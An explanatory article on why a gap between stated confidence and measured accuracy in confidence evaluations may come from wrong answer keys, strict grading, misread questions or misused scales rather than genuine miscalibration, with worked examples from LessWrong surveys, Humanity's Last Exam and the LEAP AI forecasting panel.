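# Telling genuine miscalibration apart from task misreading in confidence evaluations

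## What a confidence evaluation measures and where a gap can arise

A confidence evaluation is a test in which a person or an AI model answers questions and states how likely each answer is to be right. The evaluator then compares the stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. Psychologists have run such tests on students, clinicians and weather forecasters, and machine-learning researchers now run them on language models. Most of the tests find more confidence than accuracy. Evaluators usually take this gap as evidence about what the respondent believes, and sometimes it is, but the gap can also arise because the answer key is wrong, or because the respondent understood the question differently or used the percentage scale in a way the evaluator did not foresee.

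Suppose a respondent answers ten quiz questions and writes a percentage next to each answer: 60% for three answers, 80% for four and 100% for three. The mean is 80%, but only six of the ten answers match the answer key. Confidence is therefore 20 percentage points higher than accuracy, which would usually be interpreted as overconfidence.

### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right: of answers given at 80%, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by a condition that amounts to this:

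$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A single answer can't be well or poorly calibrated. Someone who says 70% and is wrong has made no mistake about confidence, since 30% of such answers should be wrong. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) contrasts that case with a judge who gives 70% to each of 10,000 independent statements when only 25 are true, which shows that something has gone wrong.

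The simplest measure is the confidence gap, which is mean stated confidence minus measured accuracy. A positive gap is overconfidence, and a negative gap is underconfidence. In the quiz, the gap is 80% − 60%, or +20 percentage points.

To draw a calibration curve, the evaluator groups many answers by stated confidence and plots the share correct in each group against the group's mean confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. In machine-learning papers, this plot is called a reliability diagram.

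Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the curve down to one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across the groups, or bins, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ the number of answers in all, $\text{acc}_m$ the share right in the bin and $\text{conf}_m$ its mean stated confidence. The quiz has three bins:

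| Stated confidence | Answers | Right by the key | Share right | Share of answers × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.02 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 |
| 100% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.24, a little more than the confidence gap of 0.20, because the respondent was slightly underconfident in the 60% bin. The confidence gap subtracts that bin's error from the rest, while ECE adds it. ECE has no sign, so the same value could equally describe someone very underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues made this criticism of several scores from the 1960s and 1970s, including the "mean absolute discrepancy score" of the psychologists Adams and Adams, which is essentially ECE.

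ECE depends on where the evaluator draws the bins. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put equal numbers of predictions in each. A low ECE can also be nearly worthless. If the quiz respondent had written 60% next to all ten answers, the ECE would have been exactly zero, but the ratings would not have shown which four were wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models that always state a confidence equal to their overall accuracy.

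### From the question to the score

We can divide a confidence evaluation into five stages: the question as written, the question as understood, the belief, the reported confidence, and the score. Faults can arise between each stage and the next.

*Item misreading* occurs when the respondent misunderstands the question and answers a different one from the one the evaluator meant. For example, a respondent asked for the world's tallest mountain might measure from base to summit and write "Mauna Kea, 90%", when the evaluator meant height above sea level and wanted Everest.

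The next step in the chain is the respondent's belief. A respondent may understand every question and still be too sure, or not sure enough. For example, someone might feel 90% certain of each of ten countries' capitals but get only seven right. The part of the gap that comes from the respondent's beliefs is called *belief miscalibration*, and it's the only fault in the chain that counts as genuine miscalibration.

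Turning a belief into a number can go wrong in two ways. In *scale misreading*, the respondent uses the scale differently from how the evaluator assumes, for instance by writing 50 to mean "no idea" on a question with four options, where a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. *Response noise* is random variation in the number reported for the same belief. For example, a respondent who is equally sure on both days might write 75 on Monday and 85 on Tuesday. Language models also tend to favour certain numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that three values made up between 78% and 92% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100.

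The last fault, *scoring error*, is entirely the evaluator's. For example, the key has "Burma", the respondent writes "Myanmar", and the grading program marks the answer wrong. Mishandling a confidence number is also a scoring error, and it is a particular risk with language models because a program has to extract the number from free text. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats confidence that the program cannot read as a separate failure that occurs before calibration can be computed.

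Parts of this chain come from Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), who in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* divided answering a survey question into four stages: respondents interpret the question, retrieve their thoughts and feelings about it, form a judgment, and fit the judgment to one of the available responses. Their evidence that interpretation alone can go wrong comes from a question about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. When the question came immediately after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% of respondents favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. Their explanation is that people took the bill for an anti-inflation measure and answered accordingly.

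Questionnaire designers still check interpretation and reporting separately. *Qualitative assessment of the primary care outcomes questionnaire*, an interview study of a health survey, examines whether respondents understand the question and then whether they can mark their intended response on the scale without error.

Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on a US Navy research contract that ran from 1980 to 1983, gives a similar list for confidence judgments, with seven steps from reading the question to translating a feeling of confidence into words or a number. Neither list includes scoring. An attitude survey doesn't need it, but a confidence evaluation has to compare each response with a correct answer, and the answer the evaluator uses may be wrong.

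### Why the gap does not identify its cause

The chain can be written as a sum. Taking every term as an average over all the questions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{confidence gap} ={}& (\text{stated confidence} - \text{belief}) \\
&+ (\text{belief} - \text{share right, questions as understood}) \\
&+ (\text{share right, questions as understood} - \text{share right, questions as meant}) \\
&+ (\text{share right, questions as meant} - \text{share right by the key})
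\end{aligned}
$$

The first bracket contains scale misreading and any response noise that doesn't average out. The second is belief miscalibration, the third is item misreading, and the fourth is scoring error. The middle terms cancel in the sum, and the evaluator observes only the stated confidence and the share of answers that are right by the key. The gap between those two doesn't show how much each bracket contributes.

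The quiz result has four possible explanations. The key may be wrong about two of the four answers it rejected, in which case true accuracy is 80% and there's no overconfidence. The key may be right, but two of the four may be correct answers to questions the evaluator didn't mean. The respondent may state percentages 20 points above their beliefs, writing 60 for a belief of 40%, 80 for 60% and 100 for 80%, so their average belief is 60%, which matches the accuracy. Or the respondent may mean every number and be overconfident. The record is the same in all four cases, ten percentages and six ticks. The calibration curve and the ECE are calculated from that record, so they can't distinguish between these cases.

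A gap of zero can also mislead. A respondent whose beliefs run 10 points too high, but who subtracts 10 points from each number out of modesty, will appear well calibrated.

In the 1960s, forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, gave probabilities of precipitation for periods of six and twelve hours. Nobody was certain whether they had meant to count a "trace", meaning less than a hundredth of an inch, so researchers scored the forecasts both ways. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the six-hour forecasts were too high when traces were left out and very well calibrated when they were counted. The twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated without traces and too low with them. The forecasters' measured calibration therefore depended on whether a trace counted as precipitation, and neither definition made both sets of forecasts well calibrated.

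If a simple correction removes the calibration error, the model's ratings carry information, but this doesn't show whether the error was in the belief or in the reporting. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence of four models. It then fitted a rule that replaces each stated level with the share of answers that were right at that level, while keeping the levels in order, and the ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The paper concludes that the error came from how the ratings map onto accuracy, not from a basic limit of the signal. That seems right, since the corrected ratings still helped to predict when a model would decline to answer. But the same rule would also correct the ratings of someone who sincerely felt 90% confident and was right 70% of the time, and in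 that case the error is in the belief.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A faulty answer key requires correcting the key and rescoring the answers. A misread question needs new wording, and a misread confidence scale needs a new prompt or another way of responding. Only a faulty belief calls for training the respondent or trusting it less. The wrong remedy can do harm. For example, if a developer trains a model to be less confident in correct answers because a faulty key marked them wrong, the model learns to doubt things it has right.

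In 1982, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff sorted remedies for biased judgment by whether the fault lies with the task, the judge, or a mismatch between the two. Perceptronics reproduces the scheme. An investigator who blames the task will clarify the instructions or find a better response format. One who blames the judge will train the judge, adjust the judge's numbers from outside, or plan for error. In a mismatch, the task is fair, but a different presentation would draw out more of what people know. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) based their classification of remedies on Fischhoff's distinction between blaming the person and blaming the task.

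### From weather forecasts to language models

The problem of knowing what a confidence rating means is older than the psychology of judgment. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that forecasters attach a number to every weather prediction to show how certain they were. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, 98.5% of the predictions Cooke had rated "almost certain" came true, as did 78.7% of those he had rated "doubtful". Anyone who took "doubtful" to mean an even chance would have judged Cooke badly underconfident.

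Laboratory work on calibration began in earnest in the late 1950s, lapsed for about a decade, and revived in the 1970s. By 1980 the standard result was overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that people are typically right about 60% of the time when they say they are 70% sure, right about 75% of the time when they say 90%, and wrong about 20% of the time when they are certain. People are overconfident on hard questions but often underconfident on easy ones.

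Guo and colleagues studied calibration in modern neural networks in 2017. On a standard set of images, the average confidence of a small older network closely matched its accuracy. A much deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. These networks output a probability with every label, so misreading a scale could not explain the gap. Misreading is possible again with language models, because they can be asked for their confidence in words.

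Researchers estimate a language model's confidence in three main ways. They can have the model state its confidence as a number, as *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) trained GPT-3 to do for arithmetic problems. If they have access to the model's internal output, they can read its token probabilities, the chances it assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back, which *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) did in addition to collecting stated percentages.

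These signs often disagree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with internal signals in 30 models on 10 tasks and found only weak agreement on individual answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that stated confidence conflates whether a model registers its own uncertainty with whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately. This is the same gap between belief and reported number, though token probabilities also have limits as a stand-in for belief.

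Question format also affects models' calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options. When they replaced one of the options with "none of the above", without training the models further, both accuracy and calibration got significantly worse.

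## Checking the answer key and the grading

Scoring error is the natural place to start, because an evaluator can check for it without knowing what the respondent was thinking. It also tends to make respondents look more overconfident, since a typo or an unexpected synonym can easily get a right answer marked wrong but will rarely get a wrong answer marked right.

### How marking errors distort calibration

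Let $a$ be the respondent's true accuracy, $f$ the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and $g$ the share of wrong answers that the grader marks right. Right answers make up a share $a$ of the total, and the grader accepts $1-f$ of them. Wrong answers make up the remaining $1-a$, and the grader accepts $g$ of those. Adding up the accepted answers gives

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)g$$

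Suppose a perfectly calibrated respondent gives a batch of answers at 95% confidence and gets 95% of them right. If the grader rejects 5% of the right answers and never accepts a wrong one, measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The respondent now looks overconfident by almost five points, entirely because of grading errors.

Wrongly accepted answers inflate measured accuracy most when the majority of answers are wrong. Suppose the same respondent answers another batch with 10% confidence and gets 10% right, while the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones. Measured accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%, so the respondent looks underconfident by 4.5 points.

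| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Measured, f = 5%, g = 0 | Measured, f = 0, g = 5% | Measured, f = g = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 95.25% | 90.5% |

If both error rates, $f$ and $g$, are 5%, the calibration curve crosses the diagonal at 50% and has a slope of 0.9 (in general, $1-f-g$). An evaluator who saw that curve would probably conclude that the respondent's confidence is too extreme at both ends of the scale.

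A faulty key produces both kinds of error. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) models a multiple-choice key in which, with probability $\epsilon$, a randomly chosen wrong option has replaced the right one. A right answer then fails whenever the key is wrong, so $f = \epsilon$. A wrong answer passes only if it matches the wrong key, so with $k$ options $g = \epsilon/(k-1)$. If 6% of the keys to four-option questions are wrong, $f$ is 6% and $g$ is 2%. On open-ended questions there are so many possible wrong answers that $g$ falls almost to zero, and nearly all of the distortion is apparent overconfidence. These values of $g$ assume that the key's errors are random. $g$ will be higher if the key's writer and the respondent share a misconception, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

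Strict grading can distort a confidence evaluation far more than a few errors in the answer key. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared exact matching, which accepts an answer only if its text is identical to the key's, with human judgments of 115 right answers and 26 wrong ones. Exact matching rejected 48 of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. True accuracy was therefore 82% and measured accuracy 48%, which would make a perfectly calibrated respondent look overconfident by 34 points. A looser rule, which accepts any answer containing the key's text, rejected only 19 right answers but accepted two wrong ones. Under that rule, the same respondent would still look overconfident by about 12 points.

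### Auditing a sample of answers

The evaluator rechecks a sample of answers by hand to find out how much of the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from grading errors. The most informative answers to recheck are those the respondent gave with high confidence and the grader marked wrong. These contribute most to apparent overconfidence, and sometimes the respondent is right and the answer key is wrong.

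The person rechecking should see the question and the answer but not the stated confidence, and preferably not the original grade either. Someone who knows that an answer came with 90% confidence may look harder for an interpretation that makes it correct. That would artificially strengthen the link between confidence and correctness that the evaluator is trying to measure.

Suppose a respondent gives 600 answers at 90% and 400 at 60%. Mean stated confidence is 78%, the grader marks 700 of the 1,000 answers right, and the confidence gap is +8 points. The evaluator rechecks every confident answer marked wrong and a random sample of each other group, then scales up the mistakes:

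| Stated confidence | First mark | Answers | Rechecked | Mistaken marks found | Estimated mistaken marks in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | wrong | 120 | 120 | 36 | 36 |
| 90% | right | 480 | 80 | 3 | 18 |
| 60% | wrong | 180 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | right | 220 | 55 | 3 | 12 |

The grader wrongly rejected about 42 answers and wrongly accepted about 30. True accuracy is (700 + 42 − 30)/1,000, or 71.2%, which shrinks the gap from 8 points to 6.8. An evaluator who rechecked only the confident answers marked wrong would have added 36 correct answers without subtracting any wrongly accepted ones, and would have reported a gap of 4.4 points. Evaluators can concentrate on suspicious answers as long as they also check a random sample from the other groups.

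The correction also differs by confidence level. At 90% confidence, the gap falls from 10 points to 7. At 60%, it rises from 5 points to 6.5 because the grader wrongly accepted more answers at that level than it wrongly rejected.

The error rates follow from the same counts. Of about 712 right answers the grader rejected 42, so $f$ is 5.9%, and of about 288 wrong answers it accepted 30, so $g$ is 10.4%. It's easy to confuse $f$ with the share of "wrong" marks that are mistaken, which here is 42 out of 300, or 14%. If an evaluator already has good estimates of $f$ and $g$, perhaps from an earlier audit of the same grader, the formula can be solved for true accuracy:

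$$a = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - g}{1 - f - g}$$

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. For a calibration curve, the evaluator has to correct each confidence bin separately, using error rates that hold in that bin.

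A small audit gives only a rough estimate of the marking error rate. Three mistakes in 80 rechecks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%, so the true number of wrongly accepted answers, listed as 18 in the table, could be between about 5 and 50. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a version of expected calibration error that corrects for marking errors and accounts for uncertainty in the estimated error rates.

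People who recheck answers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same accuracy formula for human graders. Adding graders and taking a majority vote helps less when the graders share a misconception. On hard questions, it is probably better to ask the checker for a source or a derivation. If a model did the first grading, its confidence in each grade can help decide which grades a person should check, as *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) proposes.

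### Regrading the LessWrong surveys

The 2014 reader survey of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, included ten general-knowledge questions. For each, respondents wrote an answer and the probability that it was right. One reader later reanalysed the public data by adding up each person's ten probabilities and subtracting the number of right answers. Someone whose probabilities add up to 6 expects six right answers, so getting only five gives a score of +1.

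With the survey organisers' marking, the average score was +0.54 questions out of ten. The reader then accepted some answers that the organisers had rejected, using simple rules about how a word began:

- for the largest bone, anything beginning with "fem", such as "femer"
- for Obama's home state, anything beginning with "haw", such as "Hawii"
- for a Norse god, anything beginning with "od" or "wo", since Wotan is the German name for Odin
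- for a question about the cell, anything beginning with "mito", such as "Mitochondira"

These rules gave the average respondent another 0.15 right answers and cut the overconfidence score to +0.39, because people expected to get 4.79 questions right and got 4.40. The mitochondria rule alone accounted for 97 of the answers newly marked right, more than half of them. The reader guessed that going through the answers one by one would add another 0.05 right answers per respondent.

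The original marking had rejected about 3.4% of right answers (0.15 out of 4.40), which produced more than a quarter of the measured overconfidence. Marking errors accounted for a larger share in groups that were less overconfident to begin with. Among 91 people who had attended a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, the overconfidence score fell from 0.32 to 0.15 with corrected marking.

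The marking errors also affected respondents outside the United States more than Americans. The new rules added an average of 0.21 right answers per respondent outside the United States and 0.11 per American, perhaps because non-native speakers misspell more English words and some of them know Odin as Wotan. An evaluator comparing the two groups under the original marking would have found an extra 0.1 questions of overconfidence among the non-Americans that was caused by the marking.

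But spelling doesn't explain everything. The reader also fitted a line through all 11,410 answers and found that accuracy rose 9.1 points for each extra 10 points of stated probability, a slope of 0.91. Rejecting 3.4% of right answers would lower a perfect slope of 1 only to about 0.97.

Before calculating any of this, the reader dropped people who seemed to have misunderstood the format or skipped questions. To stay in, a respondent had to have

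- entered a number for all ten probabilities
- entered no probability above 100
- entered at least one probability above 1, which removes people who answered on a scale from 0 to 1
- written something for all ten answers
- written no number as an answer, which removes people who put their probability in the wrong box

Each rule removed at least one person, and 1,141 remained. Without the third rule, someone who always wrote 0.9 to mean "90% sure" would have counted as almost certain that each answer was wrong.

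That mistake did get into the analysis of the 2012 survey. Another reader rechecked its published calibration table after noticing that 60.2% of the 20 people in one confidence band were supposedly right, which is impossible because 12 out of 20 is 60% and 13 out of 20 is 65%. Some people's percentages had been entered into the analysis as numbers below one, so a respondent who was 90% sure counted as 0.9 and landed in the lowest band, where a right answer looks like underconfidence. The reader corrected these entries, removed someone who had answered 150, and recalculated the table for 998 people.

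The errors had made the respondents look somewhat worse than they were, but most of the overconfidence remained. Of the 31 people who gave a probability from 65% up to 75%, only seven were right. Of the 19 who gave one from 85% up to 95%, 12 were right. The data may not have been clean even then, since someone else who looked at the column still saw percent signs, decimals and comments in English.

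### Searching benchmarks for wrong keys

The LessWrong questions had undisputed answers, so the only problem was matching responses to them. In the benchmarks used to test AI models, the key itself is often wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio for label errors. An algorithm flagged items where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the label. Crowd workers then reviewed flagged items, with five workers per item, and confirmed 51% of the flags on average. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of sketches.

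Larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. This raises $g$ for the models that evaluators care most about, and it can hide overconfidence because the model's mistakes are marked as correct.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a way to search for wrong keys using nothing but a table of which models got which questions right. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version they used, the probability that model $m$ matches the key on question $i$ is

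$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(s_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ the question's difficulty, $s_i$ how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The lower limit $c_i$ allows for guessing. The upper limit $d_i$ is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key.

On a question that is merely hard, weak models fail and strong models succeed, so $d_i$ is close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models tend to match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with $d_i$ fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if the second fit was better.

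The analysis covered 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong answer keys. Across all flagged questions, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. GPT-5.4 reached these verdicts by combining the judgments of several strong models, so mistakes that strong models share could have gone undetected.

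Evaluators with less data can get most of the benefit from a simpler check, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models gave an answer different from the key. Of the 200 top-ranked questions, 91.5% had wrong keys.

Many of the errors arose because the benchmarks' makers applied rules mechanically. In one answer key, the preferred answer about Japanese business etiquette claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors were copied from older benchmarks, and some questions had no single defensible answer. In one geometry problem, both options gave the correct angle of 37° and differed only in layout.

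This kind of search is good at finding bad keys, but it doesn't estimate $f$ and $g$. It flags the worst questions by design and misses any wrong key that strong models agree with. An evaluator still needs a random sample to correct the confidence gap.

### Errors of automatic graders

Researchers often compare confidence measures by how well they separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A common score for this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

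Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that the effect of grading errors on this score depends on whether the errors are related to the confidence measure. Let $u$ be the share of "right" marks that are mistaken and $v$ the share of "wrong" marks that are mistaken. If the mistakes are unrelated to confidence once we know whether an answer is right, their result simplifies to

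$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)(1 - u - v)$$

With $u$ at 5% and $v$ at 15%, a measure with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and one with 0.70 scores 0.66. Both look worse than they are, but the better one still comes first. (A confidence gap is less forgiving, since random rejections of right answers push it steadily upward.)

Grading errors can change the ranking of confidence measures when the errors and a measure both depend on the same thing, such as answer length. The probability a model assigns to its whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer. Graders that count how many words an answer shares with the key often penalise long answers too. A long correct answer then gets low confidence and is marked wrong, which makes the confidence measure look better at detecting errors than it is.

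Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence measures with seven grading methods, on four models and four sets of questions. When answers were graded by word overlap or text similarity, answer length did about as well as serious confidence measures. When a language model graded the answers, answer length came last. The language model graders also agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers, each rated four times.

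A model grader is usually the better choice, but it has its own problems. If the same model grades the answers and supplies the confidence, its blind spots can affect both the grades and the confidence. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* notes that a model grader can also mark the same answer differently on different runs. It can also fail to return a mark.

A grader's error rates may also depend on whose answers it grades. Fiedler measured grading quality as $1-f-g$, where $f$ and $g$ are the grader's two error rates. This is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is indistinguishable from zero. True accuracy can't be recovered from grades that poor, because the correction divides by $1-f-g$.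 At 0.09, an error of one point in measured accuracy becomes an error of about eleven. Correcting one model's accuracy with error rates measured on another model's answers can even reverse which of them appears more accurate.

Some researchers test whether a result holds up despite grading errors by adding more errors. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that 13 models were on average only 0.005 more confident, on a scale from 0 to 1, when their judgments were right than when they were wrong. Flipping 10% to 30% of the grades at random did not change the conclusion. I don't think that check could have failed, though, because random grading errors shrink this difference, and the finding was that it is tiny.

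A second check, limited to answers on which all three graders agreed, is more convincing. The difference was still just 0.008, and 38% of the judgments made with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### What the audits imply for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, is one of the few prominent benchmarks that report calibration error alongside accuracy. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reported calibration errors of 73% to 89% for the models of the time. The statistic resembles ECE but gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

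The exam consists of questions that leading models had failed. Selecting questions this way tends to collect wrong answer keys, because a correct answer to a question with a wrong key is always marked wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the others. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and about 50 with wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers could have caught these, but they did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

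Later checks found many doubtful answers. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement with the key at 15.4% overall and 18% in a health-related subset, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counts as disagreement. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

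Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the whole exam with experts and help from models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring. They then retested models on the text-only questions, before and after the repairs:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
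|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 55 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 66 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points, about as much as accuracy rose. Faulty questions and answer keys therefore account for between an eighth and a fifth of the original calibration error. For the questions whose text or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

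The remaining error is too large for wrong answer keys to explain. Even if a third of the 689 uncertain questions had wrong keys and GPT-5.2 had answered all of those correctly, its accuracy would rise by only about nine more points, and its calibration error would still be in the high twenties.

The repairs may also have biased the key slightly towards the answers that models tend to give, because models proposed repairs and helped to check them. All seven models did better on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole, and Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right compared with 29% overall. The filter would also explain this if these questions survived it because their original keys were wrong and were never especially hard to answer.

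A model's stated confidence can help show whether the question or the key is faulty. After Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question texts, the models' average confidence on those questions rose by 2 to 11 points. A model never sees the key, so a wrong key can't lower its confidence. A confident answer marked wrong is therefore a reason to check the key, while unusually low confidence is a reason to reread the question.

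Scale Labs, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, also removed some questions and replaced some of them from a backup pool. Calibration errors measured on different versions shouldn't be compared directly.

Even with a corrected answer key, the grading instructions introduce an error, because they require the grading model to record 100 when an answer contains no stated confidence. If a model leaves out its confidence on 5% of answers and would have said 60% on those, this rule raises its mean recorded confidence by two percentage points. It's safer to leave such answers out of the calibration figures and report how many there were.

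## Finding out which question was answered

Even with a correct key, some of the answers marked wrong will be right answers to a question the evaluator didn't mean to ask. This is seldom clear from the answers alone. One LessWrong survey asked for the largest bone in the human body, and a later discussion revealed that respondents had taken "largest" to mean longest, heaviest or biggest by volume. The femur is both the longest and the heaviest bone, so people who interpreted the question differently could still give the same answer. But someone who counted the space a bone encloses could defend the skull. A misreading distorts a confidence evaluation only if it changes the answer or the stated confidence.

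### The LEAP item on rapid AI progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. It collects predictions about AI from several hundred experts, from members of the public, and from "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI competes with the best human minds and can surpass them. The average expert gave the "slow" scenario a 28% chance.

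The institute asked the experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". It plans to put that choice to the panel in December 2030 and compare the votes with the predictions. On a literal reading, an expert who wrote 23 for "rapid" predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario, not that the scenario had a 23% chance of happening.

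In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share doesn't reveal a probability. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure should both write 30. Similarly, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

Another critic worked through an example with only two outcomes, rapid progress or not. Let $p$ be an expert's belief that progress will be rapid, $h$ the support the expert expects for "rapid" on the panel if progress really is rapid, and $m$ the support expected if it isn't. An expert who is asked about the panel should then answer

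$$\text{answer} = p\,h + (1-p)\,m$$

Suppose the expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If the question is how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, $h$ and $m$ are probabilities. The critic sets them at 90% and 20%, which gives 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36%. If the question is what share of the panel will choose "rapid", $h$ and $m$ are shares. The critic imagines a panel of 57, of whom 49 choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. The critic's answer is 35%, but those counts give 37%.

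The same formula can be run backwards to find what an expert who wrote 23% would have to believe:

| Question the expert answered | Answer if the belief is 23% | Belief if the answer is 23% |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% | 4% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 37% | under 1% |

The last column depends heavily on how reliable the expert thinks the panel is. If the panel's most common choice has only a 10% chance of being wrong either way, an answer of 23% to the middle question implies that the expert's own belief is 16%. If the expert is sure that every panel member will judge correctly, all three questions have the same answer.

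Even then, the wording can mislead. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree, so the true figure will be close to 0 or 100. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might write 100, the more likely result, or 51, the average. The better answer depends on how the forecast is scored.

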